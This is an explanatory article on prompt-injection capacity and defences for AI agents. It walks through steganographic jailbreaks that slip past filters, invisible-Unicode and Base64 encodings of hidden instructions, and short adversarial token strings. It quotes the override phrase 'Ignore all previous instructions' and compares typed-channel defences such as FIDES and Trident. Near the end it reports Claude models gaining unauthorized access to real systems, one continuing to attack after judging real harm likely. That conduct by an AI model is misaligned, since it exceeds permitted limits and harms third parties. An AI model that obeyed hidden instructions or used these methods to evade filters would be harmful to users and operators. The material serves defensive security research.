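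An attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. A language model normally uses random bits to choose among plausible next words, so the attacker can substitute these bits and generate an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

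Ball and colleagues extend the result to much slower filters if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key for encrypting messages to it. They also cover filters that rewrite prompts, provided the hidden message can survive the rewriting.

The researchers admit that their model is contrived. The theorem rules out a general guarantee from a fast filter that uses no information about the model's internals, but it does not show that existing models decode such messages or that a filter would fail on a particular agent. The adaptive attacks, which needed no cryptography, give more direct evidence about current filters.

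The theorem matters more for free text than for a small set of values because of its entropy assumption. The hidden bits have to fit into choices that could also appear in an innocent text. With the 2,048-bit numbers common in cryptography, the puzzle alone needs more than 4,000 bits. A long log might have room for this, but a 19-bit record does not. A shared secret key would avoid the puzzle, but the record would still need as many bits as the hidden instruction.

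With only four statuses, a designer can also run the agent on each one and see what it does, without needing a filter that predicts the model's behavior. Testing all 524,288 versions of the 19-bit record would be possible but would take a lot of computation.

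## How few bits are enough to instruct a model?

One bit is enough if the agent already plans to act on it, for example by merging a change when the build succeeds. Getting an agent to run a command that isn't in its plan usually takes a few hundred bits, because the attacker has to write the command in words the model can read. Researchers have steered models with strings of about ten tokens, but finding such strings takes a long automated search, often with access to the model's internals.

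### A receiver who doesn't know the code

The theory of covert channels usually assumes that the sender and receiver have agreed on a code. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a database that accepts an update only if every user with a copy votes for it. A user with access to secrets can send a 1 to an accomplice by voting against the accomplice's update, and a 0 by voting for it. The accomplice sees only whether the update went through, but can read the message because both know what each result means.

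An agent reads the attacker's signal unwittingly, while working for someone else, and shares no codebook with the attacker. If they shared one, the 8 bits of an exit code could select any of 256 orders, and 37 could mean "delete the release branch". Instead, the agent treats 37 as an ordinary failure. All 8 bits reach the prompt, but the agent probably acts only on whether the number is zero, so the attacker can use about 1 of them.

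Without a codebook, the attacker can use only languages the model already reads and meanings that the agent's task supplies. The attacker could put a codebook in a free-text field, but that field would usually have room for the instruction itself. A codebook might help if the agent keeps notes between sessions, because the attacker could plant it there once and then send short orders through narrow fields.

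### Three costs of one command

Suppose an attacker wants an agent to run a particular 60-character command. The number of bits the attacker must send depends on what the agent can already do.

| How the attacker conveys the command | Cost | What the receiver needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes it out as 8-bit text | 480 bits | the ability to read the text |
| Compresses it as far as English allows | roughly 60 bits | a matching decompressor |
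| Selects it from N actions | log2 N bits, or 4 bits if N is 16 | a tendency to take each of the N actions in response to some signal |

The 60-bit figure uses a 1951 estimate from Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, in which people guessed a text one letter at a time. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon replaced those letters with dashes and pointed out that the result still held all the information in the original. But to recover the original, the receiver would need an "identical twin" of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same places.

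If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits. Accounting for patterns across eight letters reduces this to about 2.3 bits, and across 100 letters to about one. A 60-character command may need more than 60 bits, because it has less context than a long passage and its wording is more technical than the literary English Shannon used. At 2.3 bits per letter, it would need 138 bits. But *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports long-range structure in English that language models learn only gradually, so a predictable sentence deep inside a long log could need fewer bits than Shannon's estimate suggests.

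A language model predicts text, so two copies of the same model could serve as Shannon's twins. The sender would use one copy to compress the command, and the receiver would use the other to restore it. But an agent's software normally doesn't decompress the fields it receives, so the compressed command would be noise to the model. The attacker therefore has to send readable text, which takes 480 bits, or 360 if the field allows only 64 symbols.

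Shannon's estimate still implies that ordinary English can use only about an eighth of a text field's capacity, measured in bits. A 60-byte field can hold 2^480 different strings, but only about 2^60 of them would be ordinary English.

Selection takes far fewer bits because the agent supplies the command. Selecting one of 16 commands takes 4 bits, whether the command is 6 characters long or 60. However, the attacker can't add to the list. An action that no permitted signal would trigger doesn't count towards N, even if the agent has a tool for it.

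### Outcomes close to the agent's own plan

An attacker can also ask for a small change to what the agent was about to do, which falls between writing out a whole command and selecting a planned one. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that resist unrelated orders also resist such changes. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. An unrelated order planted in the data is to change the user's password. The orders close to the task are to pay 51 instead or to start the payment a day later.

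The researchers tested seven models, with three attempts per task for each kind of attack. On language tasks such as answering questions and summarizing, attacks that aimed for a small error succeeded more often than unrelated attacks against every model, by 9 to 36 percentage points. The gap was large even for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Unrelated attacks succeeded against it in 3.2% of tasks, and attacks that aimed for a small error succeeded in 36.7%.

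The size of the change can also be measured by how unlikely the model finds the target answer. Gong and colleagues used Meta-SecAlign to compare the likelihood of each target answer with that of a correct answer when there was no attack. The median gap in average log-probability was 53 to 74% smaller for the small errors than for the unrelated targets, so an attack had to shift the model's probabilities less to produce the small errors.

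However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closeness to the user's task. The researchers had a language model write the small changes for each task but drew the unrelated orders from a fixed pool, so tailoring may explain part of the difference. The study is still good evidence that outcomes close to the user's task are easier to induce, but it doesn't establish how few bits would be enough, because the researchers planted full sentences in every case.

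### Decoding a hidden instruction without obeying it

An attacker might try to get an instruction past a filter by writing it in a simple code. This works only if the model decodes the instruction and obeys it.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models with instructions hidden in invisible Unicode characters. Each model received a trivia question with a hidden instruction to reply with a different word. One encoding used two invisible characters as 0 and 1, with eight characters per letter. The other used a single invisible character for each letter. Graves varied how much the system prompt explained about the encoding and whether the model could run Python code.

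Without an explanation or Python, no model gave the hidden answer more than 1.1% of the time. With Python but no explanation, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. With both, Claude Opus 4 gave it every time under the one-character encoding. GPT-5.2 did so about 70% of the time under the binary encoding but almost never under the one-character encoding, so an attacker would need to know which model the agent uses or include both versions.

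The high rates show that models can decode such text when someone tells them how. They are weaker evidence that models would obey an attacker, because the system prompt explained the encoding and described the characters as a hidden instruction. A model could reasonably take that description as permission to follow the instruction. The low rates are also ambiguous, since a model that never noticed the hidden text would get the same score as one that decoded and rejected it.

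Comparing polite and hostile instructions separates the two abilities better. Graves hid a more hostile instruction, beginning "Ignore all previous instructions", and always gave the model the full decoding rules with it. Claude Opus 4 followed this version 24% of the time, compared with 32% for the polite version, even though some of the polite trials included no decoding rules. Opus could presumably decode the hostile text at least as often, so it seems to have refused more often after decoding. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the hostile version 60% of the time, compared with 44% for the polite version. Graves suggests the forceful wording may have caused this increase, but the fuller decoding rules could also explain it.

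*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) describes a defence that relies on the same separation. It converts all outside text into Base64, which represents data with 64 printable characters. Recent models can read Base64 well enough to use the text, but are much less likely to follow instructions in it, supposedly because it looks so different from the user's request. The conversion also makes models worse at some tasks, such as answering mathematical questions.

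Encodings usually take up more space than plain text. In UTF-8, the binary encoding would turn a 60-character command into 480 invisible characters, which take up 1,440 bytes. The one-character encoding would need 240 bytes, which just fits in a Linux file name, and Base64 would need 80 bytes. A filter that allows only letters, digits, spaces and hyphens would remove the invisible characters but might leave much of a Base64 string intact.

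No published study appears to have tested whether an agent obeys an instruction spelled out in an array of integers, for example with each letter replaced by its character code. The nearest equivalent is Graves's binary encoding, which also represents letters as numbers. Graves's results suggest that an agent with a code tool could easily decode such an array if told to, but would rarely do so unprompted. The newest model in those tests was GPT-5.2, and later models may be more likely to notice a pattern.

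### Steering with ten tokens

An instruction can affect a model even if people can't read it. Some strings that look like nonsense change what a model writes next, and software can search for them.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied control theory's concept of a reachable set to language models, where it means all the outputs that some prompt can produce from a given starting text. They searched for short prompts that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. In three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they found a working prompt of up to ten tokens at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 that the model had originally rated most likely. In some cases, four tokens were enough to make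 one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

Ten tokens can carry about 150 bits, because each is a choice from tens of thousands, while choosing among 75 outputs takes only 6.2 bits. The search also used the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would affect the output. An attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate them. The researchers controlled only a single token, which is far from a full command but could be enough when a model is about to write "yes" or "no".

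*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) estimates how much input an attacker needs to control each token of output. In a model with 70 million parameters, forcing one arbitrary output token took about eight attack tokens. Input and output tokens came from the same vocabulary, so this is about 8 bits of input per bit of output. A 60-character command is around 15 tokens long, so forcing the model to output it would take about 120 attack tokens. An attacker writing in plain English needs the 15 tokens of the command and a sentence or two to make it look like a repair step. Plain English is therefore probably a more efficient way to instruct a model that follows instructions.

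Fort's rate may overestimate what real commands require, because the target tokens were random and a plausible command should be easier to induce. Fort also found a much stronger attack, in which changing the internal activations for one input token controlled more than 100 output tokens in a larger model. A build record can't change activations directly, because it reaches the model as text.

Later work has tried to control a model's decisions instead of its exact text, and has had more success with short strings. Making a model choose a particular tool out of ten, for example, means controlling only about 3.3 bits of output. *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks* (2026) hid a computer-generated string in a tool's description to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct choose that tool. A string that started at 10 tokens worked in 65% of cases. One that started at 60 tokens worked in almost all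 of them, although it made up only about 5% of the prompt.

*FlipJev* (2026) attacked a model that makes typed decisions about documents, such as yes or no. The search needed the model's output probabilities but not its internals. For each collection of documents, it tried up to 5,000 pieces of text and scored each by how far it pushed the model towards "no" on batches of ten documents. The best one for DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, reversed the decision for 63% of documents that the search had not used. The texts it found were 10 to 27 tokens long, and none contained an order to give a particular answer.

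A text that works across many documents is useful against logs because an attacker often can't know what else a log will contain. At about four characters per token, 27 tokens would also fit easily into a log cut to 256 characters. But the attacker needs a way to test thousands of candidate texts. And a text that reverses one model's yes-or-no decision may not work on an agent that reads many other signals before it acts.

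### Outputs that ordinary prompting does not reach

Other experiments found models hard to steer. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to write stories at a chosen level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model whether the story was too formal or too casual. When the first request contained no examples, none of the models could reliably cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples, two could, but they often overshot the target. Larger models did better, although a 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

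*Controllable AI* (2026) describes the levels that one of these models, Gemma3-4B, failed to reach as "provably-not-reachable" by any permitted sequence of messages. If that were true, it would be valuable for security, because a designer could certify that no input leads to a harmful output. A guarantee based on sampling can't establish this. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, the required number of samples is:

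m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

If there are ten possible outcomes, 104 random samples give a tester 95% confidence of having seen every outcome that random prompting produces at least 5% of the time. The guarantee does not cover rarer outcomes, which may be exactly what an attacker is looking for. If only one in a billion random ten-token strings works, the sample would almost certainly not include it, but a search could still find it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the chosen distribution of inputs.

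### Numbers that pass on a preference

The best-known case of numbers influencing a model is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. It concerns how a model is trained, not how an agent reads a signal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
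2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Subliminal learning is not evidence that numbers in a build record could instruct an agent, because reading the record does not change the agent's weights. It could become relevant if a developer later trained a model on such records, but it takes a lot of data. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each student model, and even one three-digit number per example would amount to about 100,000 bits.

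They also found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a certain number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, named wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 9%. They concluded that LoRA causes the effect. OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method, so this conclusion may not extend to its models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently.

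Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation that could also apply to prompts. They suggest that some unrelated tokens are entangled in a model's output, so raising the probability of "owl", for example, also raises that of "087". They also shifted a model's preferences without any training by putting such number tokens in a prompt.

This is closer to a machine signal, because a three-digit number carries only about 10 bits and would fit in a build's duration field, but a preference for owls is not an instruction. An attacker would have to find a number that the field could plausibly contain and that raises the chance of a harmful tool call enough to change what the agent does. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this.

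## Does restricting inputs to numbers and fixed choices stop injection?

If an agent reads only numbers and fixed choices, a planted sentence can't reach it, because none of the fields accept words. In published tests, this restriction cut the success rate of simple injection attacks to zero. The protection holds only if the designer limits the size of each number and the total number of answers, since many small values can together carry as much information as a sentence. The restriction barely affected the performance of an agent that scheduled meetings, but an agent that fixed software made about a third fewer successful repairs.

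### One model reads, another acts

The approach grew out of a stricter design that kept all untrusted content from the model with tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model uses the tools without ever seeing that text. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes results between them as named variables.

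Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't reach the model that has the tools, because that model receives only the variables' names.

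Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets text through can remove its protection. The summary can also contain text that deceives the user, such as a request to paste private data into a website.

Hiding a value from the privileged model also doesn't make the value correct. If the quarantined model extracts an account number from an email and the privileged model pays whatever account is in that variable, the email's sender chooses who gets the money. Later designs therefore add rules about which variables a tool may accept.

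### When the next step depends on the text

Variables are enough if the user's request already determines every step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes such a task as data independent, meaning that the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contain. In a data-dependent task, the right calls depend on the data, as when a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A privileged model that sees only VAR1 can't tell whether to create the event.

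The same problem arises with the build record. Suppose the agent should restart a build that failed because of a network fault, but alert the author if the code caused the failure. The agent can attach the hidden log to a message without reading it, but it can't decide whether to send the message.

*Trident* (2026), which presents a newer agent design of the same name, measures this loss. Its developers wrote ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 office tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted content. They tested CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system whose privileged model writes a complete program before anything reads the data. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks, while an agent without any defence completed about 86%. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with that model, a rule blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker because the call depended on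 untrusted data.

### Letting typed answers through

Willison's original proposal already had one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model four types of value: integers, floating-point numbers (which can have a fractional part), booleans (true or false) and choices from a list that the designer has checked in advance. It may combine these in lists and records. Free text stays in variables. The quarantined model may read anything, since it cannot act.

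Their most elaborate design is for an agent that fixes bugs. Without a defence, such an agent reads a bug report that any stranger could have written, then runs shell commands. The defended version works as follows:

1. The quarantined model reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories (such as "race condition"), one of three levels of difficulty and a list of suspicious code regions.
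2. Each region consists of a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as the suspected source of the bug or a test that covers it. A program numbered the files beforehand, so it can replace each file number with the file's path.
3. A planner model, which sees this record and a clean copy of the code but not the bug report, writes three repair plans in ordinary English.
4. A quarantined judge that has access to the report compares the plans and returns the number of the best one.
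5. The privileged model receives the record and the chosen plan, then repairs a fresh copy of the code.

The plans can be free text because the planner never received the stranger's words. The judge did receive them, but its choice among three plans can pass on at most 1.6 bits of information.

The privileged model still reads file paths and source code, so the design works only if strangers didn't write them. An agent that repairs a stranger's proposed change would read that person's file names and code comments directly, even if the designer had strictly limited the bug report to numbers and fixed choices.

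### Three case studies

Jacob and colleagues tested this agent and two others, each with and without the defence. In the table, "tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Agent | Model | What reaches the privileged model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | ratings from 0 to 10 | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
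| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | a list of time slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | the record above and the chosen plan | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent received 500 requests for products in a simulated store. The attacker added an instruction to one review of the right product, directing the agent to leave the page and buy something else. In the defended version, the quarantined model rates each review for how strongly it supports the product and for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median of each rating and the number of reviews, so a single hostile review has little effect if there are enough others. Completion rates are low because the task is difficult, since the agent must find a product that meets every part of the request.

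The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email, and the attacker replies asking for the user's entire calendar. In the defended version, the quarantined model converts the replies into a list of proposed times and stores the meeting's description in a variable. A separate model, which has no contact with the quarantined one, writes the agent's emails.

This design appears to let an instruction in a meeting description reach the privileged model through the user's calendar. When the two sides agree on a time, the agent copies the description from the variable into the calendar, which the privileged model reads the next time it schedules a meeting. The tests could not have revealed this because each simulated user arranged only one meeting. *Trident* avoids the problem by treating everything an agent wrote in earlier tasks as untrusted.

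The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real issues from open-source projects, each with an added request to create an unrelated file. The defence stopped every attack but reduced the share of successful repairs by 23 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the role of natural-language details in real bug reports.

All three attacks used a fixed text that was not written to exploit the typed fields. The zeros confirm that an ordinary instruction does not get through, but they are weaker evidence that the restriction would stop an attacker who knows the format. Jacob and colleagues also exclude deception from their definition of prompt injection, so an attack that only sends the agent to the wrong file would not count.

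### Can an integer carry a command?

Computers store text as numbers, so an integer can contain an injected command. A 60-character command, for example, is the same data as an integer of about 145 digits. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot contain a command because a command requires some free text, but this is mathematically wrong.

One of their own rules limits lists to a small number of items "to prevent the possibility of decoding attacks", in which a model would turn the numbers back into text. The limit is needed because a long list of numbers could carry a command.

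Limiting a list's length is also not enough by itself. Jacob and colleagues define an integer as any whole number, so a single one could hold the entire command. If the software restricts integers to 64 bits, eight of them can hold 512 bits, enough for the 480-bit command. A designer therefore has to limit both the length of the list and the range of each number.

Each of the shopping agent's ratings has 11 possible values, so it carries at most 3.5 bits. The bug-fixing record can carry much more. Suppose a project has 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each. A region can then carry 12 bits in the file number, 10 in each of its two line numbers and 3 in the role, or 35 bits in total. Ten regions can carry 350 bits, and the bug category, difficulty and choice of plan bring this to about 359, almost exactly the 360 bits needed for a 60-character command in an alphabet of 64 symbols. Even the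 calendar agent's list could carry 63 bits, if it can include or omit each of the 63 one-hour slots in the simulated week.

A model may not obey a command even if the record has room for one. Models have rarely decoded hidden text without an explanation, and little in a list of line numbers would prompt them to try. Jacob and colleagues are therefore probably right that their record won't make a current model follow a hidden command. They present this as a guarantee of the design, but it depends on how models behave. With suitable limits, the types guarantee only a maximum number of bits that the record can carry.

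### Endorsing a value because it is small

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* claims more cautiously that a boolean alone is "unlikely" to lead to an injection. The paper describes FIDES, an agent design by Microsoft researchers that tracks how much each piece of data can be trusted.

FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from both is untrusted. Because a language model's output could depend on any part of its prompt, every tool call made after an untrusted log enters the prompt is also untrusted. Before a consequential call, such as a payment, ordinary code checks the label and blocks the call if it is untrusted.

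To keep the prompt trusted, FIDES replaces untrusted values with variables but leaves trusted ones visible. When the privileged model needs information about a variable, it sends a question and a required type to a quarantined model. Constrained decoding enforces the type by ruling out, at each step, any token that would break the required format. This ensures that a boolean answer has the right format, but the answer can still be wrong.

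FIDES labels the answer with its type as well as its trustworthiness, and it ranks types by how much information they can carry. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted boolean in a consequential call but reject untrusted text, because the boolean limits untrusted influence to 1 bit.

For the task about meeting requests, the steps are:

1. The agent fetches three emails, and FIDES stores their untrusted parts in variables.
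2. The privileged model asks whether any of them requests a meeting, and requires a boolean.
3. It reads the answer, which is "true".
4. It asks the quarantined model to extract the details of the meeting into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The 1-bit limit covers only the decision to create an event. The sender still chooses the event's title and time. If wrong details could do harm, the policy also has to restrict what the tool accepts in each field.

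### How one-bit answers add up

FIDES uses the following rule to label a combination of two pieces of data:

(ℓ1, μ1) ⊔ (ℓ2, μ2) = (ℓ1 ⊔ ℓ2, μ1 ⊔ μ2)

Here ℓ is the trust label, μ is the type, and ⊔ selects the lowest label that covers both inputs. Combining trusted with untrusted therefore gives untrusted, and combining a boolean with text gives text. But combining two booleans gives a boolean, so after twenty yes-or-no questions about a log, the label is still "untrusted, boolean", although the answers can carry 20 bits. A policy that checks only this label would treat twenty answers the same as one.

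Suppose the agent wants to know which of 512 known tests failed. It can ask whether the test's number is above 256, then keep halving the range. Nine yes-or-no answers identify the test, and together they carry 9 bits, the same as a single choice from a list of 512.

Now suppose the failing test is new, and the agent tries to recover its name by asking about one character at a time. With 64 possible symbols, each character takes six yes-or-no questions, so a 40-character name takes 240. The privileged model then has 40 characters of attacker-written text, enough for about six words, although every answer it received was a boolean. A model is unlikely to ask 240 questions individually, but one that can write code could ask them in a loop.

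A safe limit therefore has to apply to all the answers combined. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, applies this principle to secrets. Its limit on how much an agent can leak uses running totals of what the agent has read and sent, "never per request".

The risk also depends on how many answers one attacker controls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) includes a pattern called map-reduce, which Willison illustrates with an agent that looks for this month's invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns a boolean for whether it is relevant, and the agent then sends the relevant files to the accounting department. With 100 files, the answers can carry 100 bits, but someone who wrote only one file controls only one bit, because the model reading that file can't affect the other answers. If an agent instead asks 100 questions about one log, whoever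 wrote the log can control all 100 answers.

### A budget for influence

*Trident* limits the total capacity of the answers in each task. An administrator sets an influence budget, β, for the task, and ordinary software deducts each answer's capacity from it before the privileged model sees the answer. The deduction depends on the range of possible answers, so it is the same whichever answer comes back.

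A failed query can also carry information, because an attacker may be able to make it fail. A second budget, σ, covers these signals at 1 bit each. If the user's decisions and all random choices stay fixed, an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions. Trident's developers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer. The limit doesn't cover the contents of variables, such as the text of an email that the agent sends without reading.

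The limit still allows many different sequences. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. A total of 32 bits, which is within the combined range, allows about 4.3 billion sequences. The developers replayed the recorded runs to estimate the effect of a 32-bit cap on each budget. With GPT-4.1, the cap would have reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 54% to 49%, and successful attacks from 4.1% to 3.1%.

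Those attack rates assume that a user approves every request. Most of the successes came from tasks in which an email or document decides what the agent should do, so the attacker's request looked like another task. The attackers' text rarely reached Trident's privileged model. An undefended agent typically received around 390 of the 428 characters in an injection, while the privileged model never received a matching piece longer than 46 characters. Any matching piece of 24 characters or more also appeared in runs without an attack or in the privileged model's own requests. The agent could still make the attacker's call, with the attacker's account number in a variable. When the developers instead assumed a user who rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack on ReplanInject succeeded.

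### FIDES on two benchmarks

The FIDES researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a simple agent without policy checks and never against FIDES with policy checks. AgentDojo's software counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none had succeeded. In some such cases, the software had counted a tool call that the policy had blocked.

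The next table gives the average share of tasks completed without an attack, with equal weight for each of AgentDojo's four environments.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple agent, no policy checks | 84% | 84% |
| Simple agent, policy checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 50% | 61% |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the policy checks, and it recovers more with o1, a stronger reasoning model that handled the variables better. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that these runs left out constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it. The results are good evidence that labels and blocked calls stop attacks, but they don't test whether it is safe to endorse a boolean.

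AgentDojo also has few tasks that would need such an endorsement, since only 20 of its 97 tasks are data dependent. Nearly all tasks in ReplanInject are data dependent. *Trident* reports that, with no attack, FIDES completed 4.4% of ReplanInject tasks with GPT-4.1 and 3.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A released version of FIDES can ask the user to approve a blocked call. With this option, it completed 37% of ReplanInject tasks under attack with GPT-4.1 and 75% with Sonnet, the highest rate of any defence with that model. But the privileged model also read free text derived from untrusted data in 73% of the GPT-4.1 runs and 90% of the Sonnet runs. After that, only the user's review could stop an injection from causing a harmful call. If the user approved everything, about 6% of attacks succeeded.

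### AgentSys and typed records that contain text

Some designs use typed records but still allow text in them. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent must specify what it wants back, such as a list of names and email addresses, before it calls a tool. A temporary worker model reads the tool's output and fills in the record. The main agent never sees the rest of the output, but a name or address can be any string.

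The main agent also checks the record loosely, accepting any valid JSON object even if its fields differ from those requested. AgentSys adds a validator model that reviews any consequential tool call a worker proposes. If the validator rejects the call, another model strips instructions from the tool's output and the worker tries again.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.7% to 0.8%. Without the validator and the stripper, the rate was 2.2%, so most of the protection comes from keeping raw output away from the main agent. This suggests that a short record can stop many attacks even when it contains text, perhaps because a worker extracting a name usually omits the instruction.

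The protection is weaker against an attacker who targets the record. Wen and colleagues raised the success rate to 1.4% by injecting an instruction for the worker to add an extra field. An automated attacker that rewrote its text after each failure reached 2.1% overall and 6.9% on banking tasks. These figures may not hold, because published defences with similar rates have failed against stronger automated searches. They also depend on the worker's judgement, whereas a strict limit in bits does not.

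Wen and colleagues also report that AgentSys slightly improves the agent's usefulness, which they attribute to the shorter prompt. Usefulness improved for two of the six models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The other four completed fewer tasks with AgentSys than without it. GPT-5.1's completion rate, for example, fell from 85% to 75%.

### What typing costs

Restricting inputs to numbers and fixed choices hurts an agent's performance less when a designer can list the relevant answers in advance. This was easy for the calendar agent, because a week has a limited number of hours. For the bug-fixing agent, Jacob and colleagues had to test extensively on a separate set of issues to choose the fields, and the agent still made about a third fewer successful repairs. A category and a list of line numbers can't replace a description of what the program should have done, or an example that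 makes it fail.

The loss can come from model mistakes rather than missing text. On ReplanInject without an attack, *Trident* completed 61% of tasks with GPT-4.1, compared with about 86% for the undefended agent. Its developers read the records of 48 failed runs with GPT-4.1 and Sonnet. In 27, the privileged model chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in another 18, the quarantined model answered incorrectly or the privileged model stopped too early. Only one run failed because the privileged model needed text it couldn't see. Better models could therefore recover much of this loss, as o1 did for FIDES. However, these were office tasks, and hidden text probably matters more when an agent has to diagnose a fault.

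The extra model calls also make Trident more expensive. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, an average run cost about 12 cents, ten times as much as a run of the undefended agent.

Many tasks that involve free text don't require the privileged model to read it. An agent can summarize a log for a developer, attach an error report to a message or file a document while the text stays in a variable. The main exception is diagnosis, and the 19-bit build record had too little detail for that.

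Requests to follow the instructions in a text, such as "do what this email says", are the hardest to protect. FIDES deliberately blocks banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. On the three such tasks in ReplanInject, attacks on Trident succeeded in 14% to 28% of runs, depending on the model, when the user approved everything. Trident's developers conclude that no policy can always tell the user's intention from the attacker's in these cases, because the user has asked the agent to follow whatever the text contains.

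## Can true-or-false values alone steer an agent into harm?

A true-or-false value can steer an agent into harm if the agent's plan already contains a harmful step and an outsider can influence the value that triggers it. In a 2026 benchmark of attacks based on false observations, about nine in ten succeeded, even when the agent had fixed its plan before reading any untrusted data. Limits on what the agent may do at each step stopped all of these attacks, but such limits can't stop an agent from taking a permitted step for a false reason.

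### Valid values that mislead an agent

The agent in the earlier example, which merges a stranger's change if the tests pass, can be misled even if it reads only the build status. The stranger's code runs during the tests and can make the test program stop early with exit code 0. The build service then records a success although most of the tests never ran, so the agent merges the change and the bad code goes into the next release.

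A failure can be just as useful to an attacker. Many teams restore the previous version of a program when a new release fails its checks, and an agent with that job would do so whenever it read "failure". An attacker may want the old version back because the new one closes a security hole. The attacker could forge the "failure" or make the check actually fail, for example by flooding the service with requests while the check runs. In the second case the recorded failure would be accurate, but a true-or-false field can't record the cause, so the agent would wrongly attribute the failure to the new release.

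An ordinary script that merges on success has the same weakness. But an engineer writes a script once and can work out beforehand who controls each value in it. An agent often makes a new plan for each task, so nobody may have checked which outsiders can influence the plan's conditions.

False information about a system's state can also contribute to harm when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models were set up to believe they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The false information amounted to a single true-or-false value, whether the environment was simulated. It probably wasn't the only cause, because when Anthropic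 edited a transcript to include stronger signs of a real network, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway.

### Should a defence have to cover deception?

Jacob and colleagues, who restricted the privileged model's input to numbers and fixed choices, exclude deception from their definition of prompt injection. There is a good case for this, because a format can restrict a field to "true" or "false" but can't ensure that the value is correct, and a person who saw only that field would make the same mistake as the agent. The narrow definition is also easier to test, because researchers can check whether an agent followed a planted instruction without deciding what it should have believed.

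The case against is that the user suffers the same damage either way. The designer also chooses which values the agent's decisions depend on, so relying on a value that strangers control is a design flaw. And typed fields can make a lie harder to notice. A careful agent could question a status of success if it saw that the full log ended with "0 tests run", but an agent that reads only the status can't.

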